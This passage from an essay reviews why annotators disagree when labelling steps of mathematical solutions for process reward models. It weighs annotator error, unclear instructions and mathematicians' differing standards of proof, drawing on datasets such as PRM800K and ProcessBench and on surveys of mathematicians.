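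Using EM to estimate annotators' error rates has practical difficulties. Dawid and Skene describe EM as "slow but sure", but *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of its solution is hard to characterise in general. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that EM often estimates error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which would mean that an annotator never or always makes a certain mistake. Their software avoids this by starting from a weak assumption that annotators are right 60% of the time, which the data can override.

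The model also needs enough overlap between annotators. If the same two people label every step as correct or incorrect, the frequencies of the four possible label combinations provide only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the share of wrong steps and two error rates for each person. Estimating them all therefore requires outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), for example, applied the model to labels from two AI classifiers and used 400 human gold labels to set its starting values.

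### Careful annotators who look careless

All these methods treat disagreement with other annotators as a sign of error, and removing people for low agreement does so most directly. An annotator who never makes a mathematical mistake might still flag unjustified leaps that colleagues let pass. If these flags change the first-error label in a third of solutions, the annotator agrees with the others at most 67% of the time and falls below the 75% threshold that Uesato and colleagues used.

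A lazy annotator who marks every step correct would agree with a typical annotator from the earlier example on 88.5% of steps, while two typical annotators would agree with each other on 87%. Researchers could detect the lazy annotator from kappa, which would be 0, or with the PRM800K quality checks, which tested whether labelers flagged particular steps.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested filters of this kind on two datasets in which other quality checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people judged whether language was harmful, and in the other, 207 crowdworkers answered questions about their experiences of the work. The researchers ranked annotators in three ways, including by average kappa with everyone else, and removed those at the bottom. The filters often removed people who disagreed and left spammers in place.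 Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from other annotators, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that it is best to remove fewer than 5% of annotators on this basis, whereas Uesato and colleagues removed 19%.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Uesato and colleagues. Questions about harm or working conditions are matters of opinion, so a minority answer is not a mistake, whereas arithmetic has right answers. The researchers also checked the disputed labels themselves instead of relying on the agreement rate alone. That inspection is good evidence that the four annotators were careless, and it supports their removal better than the 75% threshold does. But the researchers inspected people they had already identified using the threshold, and they judged mistakes by their own standard. Inspecting a few annotators with high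 agreement as well would have shown whether those annotators made fewer mistakes or made mistakes that others shared.

The Dawid-Skene model has a similar weakness. It assumes one true label per step, so if a minority of annotators consistently apply a stricter rule, the model treats their extra flags as a high rate of false alarms. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated this with 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in another. As the groups differed on more items, majority voting and the Dawid-Skene model kept recovering the larger group's labels but missed more of the smaller group's. Ivey and colleagues warn that such models can lead a project to mistake good annotators for bad ones.

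They respond with a modified model, NUTMEG, which gives each group its own true label for every item and still estimates how often each annotator departs from their group's label. In the simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an extension of the Dawid-Skene model. However, a project has to know which group each annotator belongs to or infer it from their labels. Demographic groups are an obvious place to start for opinions about offensive language, but it is less clear how to group people who differ over how much justification a proof needs.

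### Errors that everyone misses

The likelihood multiplies the annotators' probabilities, which is valid only if, for steps with the same true label, one annotator's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This is rarely quite true, because some errors in the steps are harder to see than others. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project to mark names in text, in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. Annotators of mathematics who all read the same reference solution might well make the same mistakes too.

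Suppose that each annotator still catches 70% of errors overall, but a fifth of all errors are too subtle for any of them to notice, and each catches 87.5% of the rest. Among steps that all three pass, 2.5% are now wrong instead of 0.3%. When only the careful annotator flags a step, the chance that it contains a real error falls from 61% to 21%, because the others would probably have noticed any error that this annotator could see. If only the other two have this blind spot, the chance is 79%.

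Votes from three annotators are not enough to determine which of these is right. With two labels there are eight possible voting patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, so estimating them uses all seven numbers and leaves none to test whether the annotators' errors are independent. A fourth annotator would help, because there would then be 15 numbers for nine unknowns.

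Repeated votes by an AI judge can share many errors. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a model voted eight times on each proof, and about 42% of proofs passed every vote. Human annotators found substantive errors in 7.5% of a sample of these, and they accepted only about half of the proofs overall. If the votes had been independent, only about 0.5% of the unanimous passes would have contained errors, even if each vote had missed half of the flawed proofs. Eight people would probably have more varied blind spots than a model voting eight times, so the 7.5% figure doesn't carry over directly to human annotators.

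A defender of the Dawid-Skene model can reply that every statistical model simplifies. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* calls Dawid-Skene a simplified version of reality that has nonetheless proved very useful. Gold labels provide a partial check because they can show that many annotators mark the same wrong step as correct, but they can only reveal errors that the researchers noticed themselves.

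### Discarding what remains

When annotators can't settle a disagreement, projects sometimes drop the item, as Zheng and colleagues did with about 30% of solutions for ProcessBench. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, brings in a third annotator when two disagree and discards the solution if all three give different labels.

If the error view is right, discarding steps on which annotators disagree removes unreliable labels, but it also removes a disproportionate share of the wrong steps. Keeping only the steps on which all three annotators from the first example agreed would discard 63% of the wrong steps but only 14% of the good ones. The share of wrong steps in the dataset would fall from 10% to less than 5%, and those that remained would mostly be easy to spot. An automatic checker that caught only obvious mistakes could then look better than it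 was. Discarding solutions only when no majority forms would remove less data, but it too is likely to remove more hard cases than easy ones.

It is reasonable to discard disputed steps from a benchmark, because a wrong gold label penalises a checker for being right. A smaller set of settled cases may also be more useful than a larger set of doubtful ones, provided readers know the scores apply only to the settled cases. The case for discarding is weaker for training data, because a PRM will also have to score steps like the discarded ones. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends finding out why annotators disagree before filtering by agreement, ideally by inspecting the disputed items by hand. It also recommends adding difficult cases to the guidelines rather than removing them from the data.

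### When annotators compare notes

If slips cause most disagreements, discussion should usually end with someone admitting a mistake. Two proof-grading and error-finding projects that discussed their disagreements report less clear-cut outcomes. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts independently graded more than 40% of solutions on a scale from 0 to 7 and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point. The paper attributes small differences over partial credit to ambiguities in the written proofs and to subjective judgment, even though the experts had a marking scheme. The experts resolved these differences through discussion, but their consensus doesn't show that either of them had been wrong.

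*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a pilot in which annotators looked for the first false step in each of 18 solutions. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly where it was, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. Some of those near misses could be slips. But in the discussion afterwards, the largest source of disagreement was how to treat exploratory reasoning, and the project then adopted a rule for it.

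## The case that disagreement comes from unclear questions

A rule for exploratory reasoning can reduce disagreement only if annotators had been answering different questions, and many other disputes about steps could have the same cause. The two annotators of the 7²⁰²⁶ solution would probably agree that the claim about the cycle is true and that the solution gives no reason for it. They label it differently because nobody told them whether "correct" means true or justified. A second look at the step or more training in mathematics would not settle which meaning to use.

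The argument is strongest where careful projects have given annotators opposite instructions for the same kind of step, because an annotator without instructions could reasonably label such a step either way.

### Where a step begins and ends

Uesato and colleagues counted every line of a solution as a step, including blank lines. In one of their problems, the model must find how many fish Anakin and Locsin caught in total. It correctly adds their catches, 19 + 13 = 32, then leaves a line blank and gives 32 as its final answer. An annotator marked the blank line as the first major mistake, although Uesato and colleagues would have accepted the solution.

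A blank line contains no false information and doesn't have to be undone, so under their definition of a major mistake the annotator was, strictly speaking, wrong to call it one. But the definition seems to have been written for steps that contain words, and someone who expected every step to contribute something could easily fail an empty one. The correct final answer got the same verdict because it came after the blank line.

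This was one of five solutions chosen at random from those that had right answers but that annotators had marked as flawed. Five is far too few to estimate a rate, but if this case is at all typical, formatting caused some of the low agreement on right-answer solutions (kappa 0.34). The problem is also loosely worded. Starfish aren't fish, so a literal reader would count 17. Uesato and colleagues dropped training solutions to problems that annotators flagged as ambiguous, but this only helps when someone notices the ambiguity.

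Zheng and colleagues worried that uneven steps would make it hard to hold annotators to one standard. Some solutions were split into many short fragments that weren't complete thoughts, while others put several deductions in one paragraph. The team therefore used a language model to divide the text again. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team discarded those whose final answer had changed.

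In one of these solutions, the model gives √(a² − b²) as the distance from the centre of an ellipse to each focus, then calculates √(25 − 9) = 4. Suppose the solution had instead included a plan to add the two squares in one fragment and √(25 + 9) in the next. One annotator could place the first error at the plan and another at the calculation, even though both had spotted the same mistake. Joining the fragments into one step removes the choice between these locations. Such splits may partly explain why, in the pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, agreement on the location of the first false step rose once neighbouring steps counted as a match.

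Longer steps create a different problem. If a paragraph contains three sound deductions and one small slip, the annotator has to decide whether the slip makes the whole paragraph incorrect.

### Steps built on a mistake

Many school examiners would give credit for a valid deduction from an earlier mistake, a convention known as "error carried forward". Pandit and colleagues ruled this out because a solution in a mathematics competition must be correct throughout to earn full points. Zheng and colleagues avoided the question by asking only for the first error.

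Annotators who don't know which convention to use can have very low agreement without making any mistakes. In a ten-step solution with an error at step 4 and valid deductions from it afterwards, one annotator might mark steps 4 to 10 incorrect, while another, who gives credit for valid deductions, marks only step 4. They would agree on four of the ten steps, with a kappa of 0.09. If they had been asked to label only the first error, both would have chosen step 4.

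Up to a third of the labels in Hard2Verify could depend on the convention. The benchmark's annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps incorrect. The accuracy figures that Pandit and colleagues publish for AI checkers imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contained an error, so 158 of the incorrect steps were first errors and the other 622, about a third of all steps, came later. Some of those later steps contain new mistakes and would be marked incorrect under either convention.

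Even with the instruction, annotators have to work out which steps depend on the mistake. A solution might make a mistake in its first case and then start a second case that doesn't use the first. Under the Hard2Verify rules, the steps in the second case can still be labeled correct, whereas Uesato and colleagues would automatically label them incorrect.

### How much a solution may leave out

An otherwise correct proof about all positive integers that omits the case n = 1, where the claim is obvious, would pass in *The Open Proof Corpus* but have a step marked incorrect in Hard2Verify. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* passed any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7, and omitting an easily proved edge case loses only one point. The Hard2Verify annotators had to record every error, "no matter how minor", and a missing case makes the last step of a proof incorrect. Lack of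 skill is an unlikely explanation for the opposite labels, because the judges had competed in an Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection, and most of the Hard2Verify annotators had graduate degrees.

Detailed guidelines can also conflict. Under the guidelines for *The Open Proof Corpus*, a proof can pass if it skips a step that follows without much reasoning, but it fails if it generalises from a pattern without proving the relevant properties. The claim about the last digits of powers of 7 fits both descriptions, since its justification takes a sentence but the model generalised from four cases. The project also told judges to assume that a model that skipped a step didn't know how to derive it, because the models had been instructed not to skip steps. This suggests the claim should fail, but a strict reading would also disallow the skips that the first guideline permits.

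Zheng and colleagues considered error categories too hard to apply, so they did not ask the ProcessBench experts to record the type of each error. The labels therefore cannot show how many of the disputes were about missing justifications.

### True steps that lead nowhere

Suppose the solution about 7²⁰²⁶ also included the line 2026 = 2 × 1013. The line is true and easy to check, but it doesn't help solve the problem. An annotator who judges correctness will mark it correct, and one who judges progress will object.

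PRM800K has a neutral label that could cover this line, but Lightman and colleagues define it in two conflicting ways. In the body of the paper the label marks ambiguity, and in the appendix it marks a correct and reasonable step that makes no progress.

The line 2026 = 2 × 1013 could be neutral under either definition. A subtly misleading step is neutral under the definition in the body but probably negative under the one in the appendix, because such a step is hard to describe as reasonable. In the second phase of labelling, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so the choice between neutral and negative also affected whether they labelled the rest of the solution.

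Labelers worked from a longer set of instructions, which Lightman and colleagues released separately, so the contradiction doesn't prove that the labelers were confused. Anyone who uses the dataset still has to decide what a neutral label means.

Lightman and colleagues saw this flexibility as an advantage because they could wait until they scored solutions to decide whether neutral counts as positive or negative. Suppose a PRM gives a step that restates the problem a 30% chance of being positive, 68% of being neutral and 2% of being negative. The step scores 0.98 if neutral counts as positive and 0.30 if it counts as negative. Multiplying the scores of three such steps gives 0.94 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

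They tried both choices with two ways of combining the step scores. In each test, they used the PRM to pick one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and measured how often the chosen solution had the right final answer.

| | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as positive | 78.2% (391 problems) | 77.6% (388 problems) |
| Neutral counts as negative | 77.4% (387 problems) | 77.8% (389 problems) |

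With a 2023 model, counting neutral labels as positive led to four more problems solved under product scoring and one fewer under minimum scoring. Lightman and colleagues call these differences minor, and the table supports that description.

The ambiguity may still have done harm. All four results come from the same PRM, trained on the same labels, so they don't show what would have happened if the labelers had worked to one clear definition. The test also measured only how well the PRM chose among finished solutions. During the first phase of labelling, solutions grew one step at a time from a step marked positive or, if there was none, from a neutral one. Many got stuck in long runs of reasonable neutral steps that made hardly any progress. A model rewarded for neutral steps might learn to write the same way.

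Later projects have interpreted PRM800K's neutral label in opposite ways. Zheng and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when they trained a PRM on the dataset. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, treated them as free of errors but not good enough for a positive final label. The same label from the same labeler therefore raised a step's score in one PRM and lowered it in the other.

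### Pilot rounds and revised guidelines

One remedy is to find the gaps in the instructions before the main work begins. Pandit and colleagues labelled three model solutions themselves, went through examples with the annotators and revised the instructions based on their feedback. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs in a pilot, with around 35% graded twice, and the organisers encouraged the judges to ask about even small ambiguities. Neither project reports agreement before and after its revisions, so it is unclear how much the revisions helped.

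*The Open Proof Corpus* also provides evidence against the view that unclear questions cause most disagreement. Throughout the project, a coordinator reviewed disputed proofs to see whether the judges had misunderstood the instructions, found them ambiguous or overlooked an error. Most disputes came from overlooked errors, which clearer instructions could not have prevented. Judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them graded.

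This matters a good deal, but the pilot had probably removed the worst ambiguities by then. The judges also gave a single verdict on each proof, so they did not have to decide how to label a step that followed an error. The coordinator, as one of the project's core authors, may have found it easier to recognise an overlooked error than a gap in the guidelines.

Some questions are difficult to make clear. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to correct the mistaken step as well as find it, but struggled to explain precisely what they wanted. Some corrections gave the result of a calculation before the calculation, an order that is hard for a language model to follow. The researchers also had no easy way to measure agreement on the corrections.

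### Asking separate questions

If one label covers several properties, annotators could label each property separately. The two annotators of the 7²⁰²⁶ solution could then both record that the claim about the cycle is true and that the solution gives no reason for it.

Pala and colleagues built a PRM, PathFinder-PRM, around this idea. It first predicts whether a step is mathematically sound and whether it is consistent with the problem and the earlier steps. It then uses those two predictions to estimate a third label, which is positive only if the step is free of errors and a good way to proceed. A neutral step from PRM800K gets the labels (1, 1, 0), which means it passes the first two tests but fails the third.

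To test the design, Pala and colleagues trained a simpler version that predicted only the third label. On ProcessBench, the full model scored 69.5 and the simpler one 67.6. When they trained both versions on PRM800K alone, the scores were closer, at 65.2 and 64.9. The simpler versions were also better at spotting redundant and circular steps on another benchmark, PRMBench, which is surprising because the full design was meant to separate errors from wasted effort. These scores are from 2025 and are now dated, and even at the time they were modest evidence for the design.

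They are even weaker evidence about annotators, because nobody asked people the separate questions. Pala and colleagues inferred the three labels from the original verdict for steps that PRM800K labelers had marked positive or neutral, and used a language model to generate them for negative steps.

Studies that asked people separate questions have had mixed results. Agreement still varied widely on every question in *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting*, and the graders for IMProofBench agreed far more often about a proof's result than about its logic. But separate labels show which question people disagree about, so a project can rewrite it or collect more votes on it.

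### Letting annotators say they are unsure

Another remedy is to let annotators report that a case is unclear. The judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* could mark a verdict as uncertain, which the project found especially useful for nearly correct proofs with subtle errors. They marked fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain, but disagreed on 9.6% of those graded twice. If uncertain verdicts were equally common among the proofs graded twice, they would account for less than a third of the disagreements even if every one fell on a disputed proof.

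In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) offered a similar option to four annotators checking a tool that finds failures in long chains of reasoning. The annotators rarely used it, except when judging whether a model had abandoned an approach that could still have worked. They left about one in eight of those cases undecided, 11 in all. Li and colleagues then showed them the steps that had led to the abandoned approach and the tool's verdict on whether it was still workable, and the annotators settled 9 of the 11. So in most of these cases the question was clear enough, but the annotators had lacked information. The tool's verdict may have swayed them, although they rejected it in two of the nine.

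The same study also shows why an "uncertain" option can fail to reveal an unclear question. Under the tool's rules, deriving a result again counts as repetition, but restating it does not. Li and colleagues showed one annotator 45 restatements and asked whether each was a repetition. The annotator said yes to 21: 16 of the 25 that restated the model's own earlier results, but only 5 of the 20 that restated information given in the puzzle. The annotator was using a broader definition than the tool, and could have applied it without feeling unsure or noticing that the question could be read another way.

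### Does a rule resolve a disagreement or hide it?

If 30% of annotators would fail a true step that lacks a reason and 70% would pass it, two annotators chosen at random will disagree about such steps 42% of the time. If new guidelines require annotators to pass these steps, and everyone complies, the disagreement disappears. But the new labels would be the same if the original split had been 10 to 90 or 50 to 50.

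A defender of the rule can say that it resolves the disagreement, because the project has decided what its label means. Annotators who prefer fuller proofs can still apply a lenient rule accurately. Anyone who later uses the data can read the rule, whereas labels made without one mix several standards in unknown proportions. Li and colleagues took this approach when they built reference labels for their tool, using written rules rather than the level of agreement to determine which label was correct. AI judges labelled the steps from the rules, a person ruled on each remaining disagreement, and the team added the ruling to the rulebook and applied it to the whole dataset.

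A critic can reply that the rule only moves the disagreement to a place where nobody can count it. A few people settle the question when they write the guidelines, so high agreement afterward shows that annotators followed the guidelines, not that their labels are right. The Hard2Verify annotators could all agree on how to label a missed edge case, and so could the judges for *The Open Proof Corpus*, yet the two groups would give it opposite labels.

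Both are right about some steps. Hardly anyone has a considered view on blank lines, so a rule about them settles the matter and loses no information. For steps built on a mistake, a project can avoid choosing a convention by recording the first error and marking which later steps depend on it. Users can then derive either set of labels. But mathematicians do have views about how much a proof should explain, so those who disagree with a rule about missing reasons will still disagree after following it. A project could keep a record of this disagreement by having several people label a sample of steps before it introduces the rule, and publishing those labels with the rest. The pilot for *The Open Proof Corpus*, in which judges graded roughly 100 proofs twice before the organisers settled the guidelines, would have been a good opportunity to do this.

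## The case that annotators hold different standards

Of 109 research mathematicians who read the same short calculus proof, 29 judged it valid and 80 judged it invalid. Lack of training probably doesn't explain this split. Most of those who accepted the proof still accepted it after seeing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Two annotators could likewise read a step carefully, understand the question in the same way and still label the step differently because they have different standards for good reasoning.

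### A split over one calculus proof

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) surveyed mathematicians on whether a proof was valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and people who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity.

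Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, describe the proof as undergraduate-level analysis that uses substitutions and limits to show that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c. Mathematicians who rejected it gave three different reasons. An argument of the same general kind appears in *The tidiness of elementary mathematics*, and a version of it starts from the usual formula for integrating a power:

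∫₁ˣ tᵏ dt = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1) / (k + 1)

The formula fails at k = −1, where its right-hand side becomes 0/0, but that side approaches ln x as k approaches −1. Concluding from this that the integral of 1/t is ln x assumes that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit. This is true for these functions, but not for all functions. For example, a spike can grow taller and narrower while keeping an area of 1, even though its height at every fixed point ends up at 0. A reader who knows that the limit and integral can be swapped here may accept the argument as it stands, while another may want the proof to include a justification. The proof in the survey may have had different weak points, but readers could disagree about it in a similar way.

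Two mathematicians chosen at random from the survey would disagree about the proof 39% of the time. A panel of three, deciding by majority vote, would pass it about 17% of the time.

Pointing out a gap in a proof usually did not change the minds of people who had accepted it. If they had missed the gap, most of them should have changed their minds. They may have been reluctant to reverse an answer they had just given, but it seems at least as likely that they had seen the gap and thought it harmless. Some of the results do fit the view that disagreement is error, because someone who has found a gap has something definite to be confident about, while someone who accepts a proof may have missed the gap.

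Hanna and Larvor warn against concluding that mathematicians disagree about what "valid" means. The participants may have read quickly, and people tend to find an argument sound when they already believe its conclusion. Hanna and Larvor also suggest that a printed proof should be regarded as instructions from which readers build their own argument. The 29 participants who accepted the proof may have meant that they could turn it into a valid argument, in which case all 109 could share a definition of validity. Giaquinto (2016) likewise says, in a talk abstract titled *Mathematical proof*, that the data do not rule out an objective standard.

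These are good objections to a philosophical conclusion about proof, but they matter less for step labels. An annotator who passes any step that a competent reader could complete will label differently from one who passes only steps that are already complete, even if both would define a valid proof in the same words.

### Single inferences

In most of the studies, mathematicians judge whole proofs, whereas a step annotator judges one inference at a time. Hanna and Larvor describe a closer comparison, in which Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2019) asked mathematics professors about inferences drawn from graphs. Very few professors accepted inferences that depended on the graph being drawn precisely, but a little more than half accepted inferences that would still hold if the drawing were slightly distorted. Two professors chosen at random would disagree about half the time on inferences of the second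 kind.

Hanna and Larvor illustrate the difference with the graph of x − sin x. A reader needs a precise drawing to see that the curve rises everywhere, because a slightly different function could look the same. Once the reader knows that the curve always rises, a rough sketch is enough to show that it crosses zero only once. That conclusion also follows without a picture, since a function that always rises cannot return to a value it has left. As with the claim about the last digits of powers of 7, the inference is correct and the missing reason is short.

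The professors judged whether the inferences were acceptable in an undergraduate class, and they might have been stricter about a journal article. But if standards depend on the setting, that is also a reason to expect disagreement among step annotators, who judge solutions that are neither lectures nor journal articles.

### Ruling out mistakes in advance

A survey can reduce the role of error by telling participants that the argument contains no false statements. In *Proof as a cluster concept in mathematical practice*, Weber (2015) asked 108 mathematicians to read four arguments and assume that every statement was true and every calculation was right, so that they had only the type of reasoning to judge.

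One argument was a Mathematica command that evaluated an infinite sum and returned π. The *American Mathematical Monthly* had published it as a proof, even though readers cannot follow the software's reasoning line by line. In another, a student noted that 1, 9 and 25 are odd and concluded that the square of every odd number is odd.

Weber found remarkable agreement among mathematicians about the student's argument and about a typical proof, but they disagreed about arguments that had some of the usual features of proof and lacked others. Weber explains this by treating proof as a "cluster concept", a category with several typical features, none of which defines it alone. A typical proof is convincing, deductive and short enough for a person to survey. Readers can fill in its gaps, it uses accepted notation and forms of inference, and other mathematicians have approved it. It makes little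 difference which feature a reader cares about most when an argument has all of them, but if one is missing, readers have to decide how much it matters.

Even a reader's ability to fill in the gaps is not an absolute requirement. Weber asked the mathematicians to imagine a respected colleague telling them that someone had proved a conjecture in their field. On average, they put the probability that they could fill every gap in the proof at 78%, and only 13% were certain that they could.

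The verdict on the student's argument is a problem for the view that the dispute over the 7²⁰²⁶ solution is about standards. The student generalised from three cases and the model from four. Both conclusions are true, and one sentence would justify either. If almost all mathematicians reject the student's argument, perhaps the annotator who passed the model's claim was simply too lenient.

But the student was asked to prove a general claim, while the model was asked to find a digit and used its general claim along the way. An annotator who treats the model's solution as a proof can reject its claim on the same grounds that the mathematicians rejected the student's argument, while one who treats it as a calculation can reasonably ask only whether the method is reliable.

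Mathematicians who agree that examples do not prove a claim can still differ widely about how convincing the examples are. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos describe an experiment on a number sequence that was said to contain no perfect squares. Mathematicians learned that, in the first 10,000 terms, every odd-numbered term left a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and every even-numbered term left a remainder of 3. No perfect square leaves either remainder, but the mathematicians had no proof that the pattern would continue. They rated the persuasiveness of this evidence at 44 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, with answers at both ends of the scale. Eight of the 49 found it at least as persuasive as some proofs they read, and 11 found it not very persuasive.

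### The same proof from a colleague and from a student

A mathematician's standard for a proof can depend on who they think wrote it. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, interviewed nine research mathematicians at one American university about three short proofs with details left out. The mathematicians generally thought the proofs were good when the interviewers said that a colleague had presented them in a lecture. Most became more critical when the interviewers then attributed the same proofs to a student.

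Several mathematicians said that gaps in a colleague's lecture could be useful because they made students think. In a student's work, the same gaps raised doubts about whether the student knew the missing reason. Expectations also depended on the course and the type of assessment. One would accept an incomplete proof from a student of advanced analysis but be less convinced by it in an introductory course. Three would be more lenient in an exam than in homework.

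Step annotators who read a model's solution as a colleague's work may fill the gaps themselves, while those who read it as a student's may count the gaps as signs of ignorance. The guidelines for *The Open Proof Corpus* required annotators to treat skipped steps as they would in a student's work. When a project gives no such instruction, some apparent differences in standards arise because the question given to annotators was unclear.

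An instruction would not have removed all the differences among the nine mathematicians, though, because they also disagreed when all of them were grading student work. One would "deduct heavily" for a proof that was only a series of equations. Another did not mind a jump from "n² is even" to "n is even", reasoning that a student who could write the rest of the proof must understand why the step holds.

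Interviews with nine people at one university cannot show how common these attitudes are. The interviews may also have suggested that the author ought to matter, because everyone saw the colleague's version first and was then asked about the same text with a new author. A larger experiment described by Weber and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 190 mathematicians to read an argument with or without the name of its author, the well-known mathematician J. E. Littlewood. The name raised the average persuasiveness rating by more than 17 points out of 100. But that argument was not a proof, and the effect disappeared when mathematicians rated deductive proofs. The researchers suspected that those proofs may have been too simple for the author's name to matter.

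### Ratings of rigour and beauty

Mathematicians can also disagree about a proof's qualities when they are not asked to accept or reject it. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 112 mathematicians, including 47 PhD students, to rate how accurately 20 adjectives described a proof. Sixteen of the adjectives measured four qualities: aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility.

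The theorem is that if finitely many points do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof pairs each line through at least two of the points with each point not on that line, and picks the pair with the smallest distance between them. If the chosen line contained a third point, another pair would be closer, a contradiction. The proof comes from a book of proofs selected for their elegance, yet 60.4% of the mathematicians rated it below the midpoint for aesthetics.

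A statistical analysis sorted the mathematicians into three groups. The largest, with 51 people, gave the proof high ratings for aesthetics, precision and utility. A second group of 25 found it useful but rated it low on the other qualities, and the remaining 36 rated it low on everything. Neither research area nor career stage reliably predicted the ratings, and Inglis and Aberdein say they have no good explanation for the differences.

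Precision is more relevant to step labels than taste in proofs, which may have little to do with them. The precision score combined ratings for "careful", "meticulous", "precise" and "rigorous". Of the people surveyed, 51 belonged to a group that rated the proof high on precision and 61 to groups that rated it low. The proof states its decisive inequality beside a diagram without calculating it, which may have satisfied some readers more than others. Random answers probably do not explain the split, because people who chose one of the four adjectives tended to choose the others too. However, a reader can accept a proof despite thinking it lacks rigour, so the ratings do not show that anyone would have failed it.

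### Where mathematicians agree

The best evidence against widespread differences in standards comes from Weber and Czocher (2019), who asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. *What do mathematicians mean by proof* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2021) reports that nearly everyone accepted the two typical textbook proofs and everyone rejected an argument from examples. The mathematicians were divided only over a proof that relied on a computer and one that consisted of a picture.

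The table compares those verdicts with the split over the calculus proof. The last column gives the chance that two mathematicians picked at random would disagree, calculated from the share who accepted each argument.

| Argument | Share who accepted it | Chance that two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook proofs (Weber and Czocher) | More than 98% | Less than 4% |
| Argument from examples (Weber and Czocher) | 0% | 0% |
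| Computer-assisted proof (Weber and Czocher) | 62% | 47% |
| Visual proof (Weber and Czocher) | 39% | 48% |
| Calculus proof (Inglis and colleagues) | 27% | 39% |

Davies, Alcock and Jones describe this as a central consensus with ambiguity at its edges. If most steps in a model's solution resemble textbook mathematics, differing standards should seldom cause competent annotators to disagree, so most of the disagreement in the datasets would have to come from mistakes or unclear instructions.

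The calculus proof is a problem for this argument because it used ordinary undergraduate methods, with no picture or computer, and mathematicians still disagreed about it almost as often as about the unusual proofs. Textbook authors and editors try to remove doubtful steps, so agreement about textbook proofs does not show how mathematicians will judge a familiar kind of argument that contains one. Solutions written by models often contain such steps. Human authors also leave them in, and Greiffenhagen notes that reviewers of mathematical papers can disagree about whether a proof has substantial gaps.

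The main study by Davies, Alcock and Jones provides further evidence of consensus. They collected 175 short explanations of what mathematicians mean by proof, 130 from undergraduates and 45 from mathematicians. Another 29 mathematicians compared the explanations in pairs and chose the better one each time. When the researchers split these judges into two groups at random, the groups' rankings had a typical correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.39 for judges without mathematical training. The researchers conclude that mathematicians broadly agree on what people should say about proof. But mathematicians who agree on a description of proof may still disagree about particular cases, as Hanna and Larvor suggested for the calculus proof.

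Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues found even stronger agreement with the same method in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*. They gave 38 mathematicians pairs of proofs from a set of nine and asked which proof in each pair better explained why a cubic equation has only the solutions 1 and 4. When they split the mathematicians into two random groups, the groups' scores for the proofs had an average correlation of 0.947. This seems to contradict the wide spread that Inglis and Aberdein found.

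A correlation between groups is much easier to achieve than agreement between two people, because individual differences average out within each group. The published scores make it possible to estimate how often two people would agree. Mejía Ramos and colleagues fitted a model in which proof i has a score βᵢ, and the probability that a mathematician prefers it to proof j is

P(i preferred to j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

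The highest-rated proof, a short written solution, scored 1.52, and a one-line factorisation came second with 1.23. The formula implies that mathematicians would prefer the first to the second only 57% of the time, but would prefer the first to the lowest-rated proof, a numerical computation that scored −2.70, 99% of the time. If each mathematician prefers one proof in a pair with probability p, two mathematicians agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This averages about 71% over all 36 pairs, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Mejía Ramos and colleagues do not report this estimate, but it follows from their model and is much less impressive than 0.947.

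The judges in this study also compared proofs, whereas Inglis and Aberdein's participants rated a single proof. Mejía Ramos and colleagues think this difference in method explains most of the contrast, since people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate one. Two annotators could agree on which of two steps is better justified and still have different thresholds for calling a step correct. Agreement about comparisons is therefore weak evidence of agreement about step labels, which are ratings of single steps.

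More detail does not always satisfy more readers, either. Two of the nine proofs used the same algebra, but one set out many more of its steps in a two-column table. The longer version scored −0.18 and the shorter one 1.52, so mathematicians would prefer the shorter one about 85% of the time. The mathematicians were judging explanation rather than correctness, but the result suggests that a model can't prevent disputes over justification simply by writing out every step.

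### Standards of reasoning and conflicts of value

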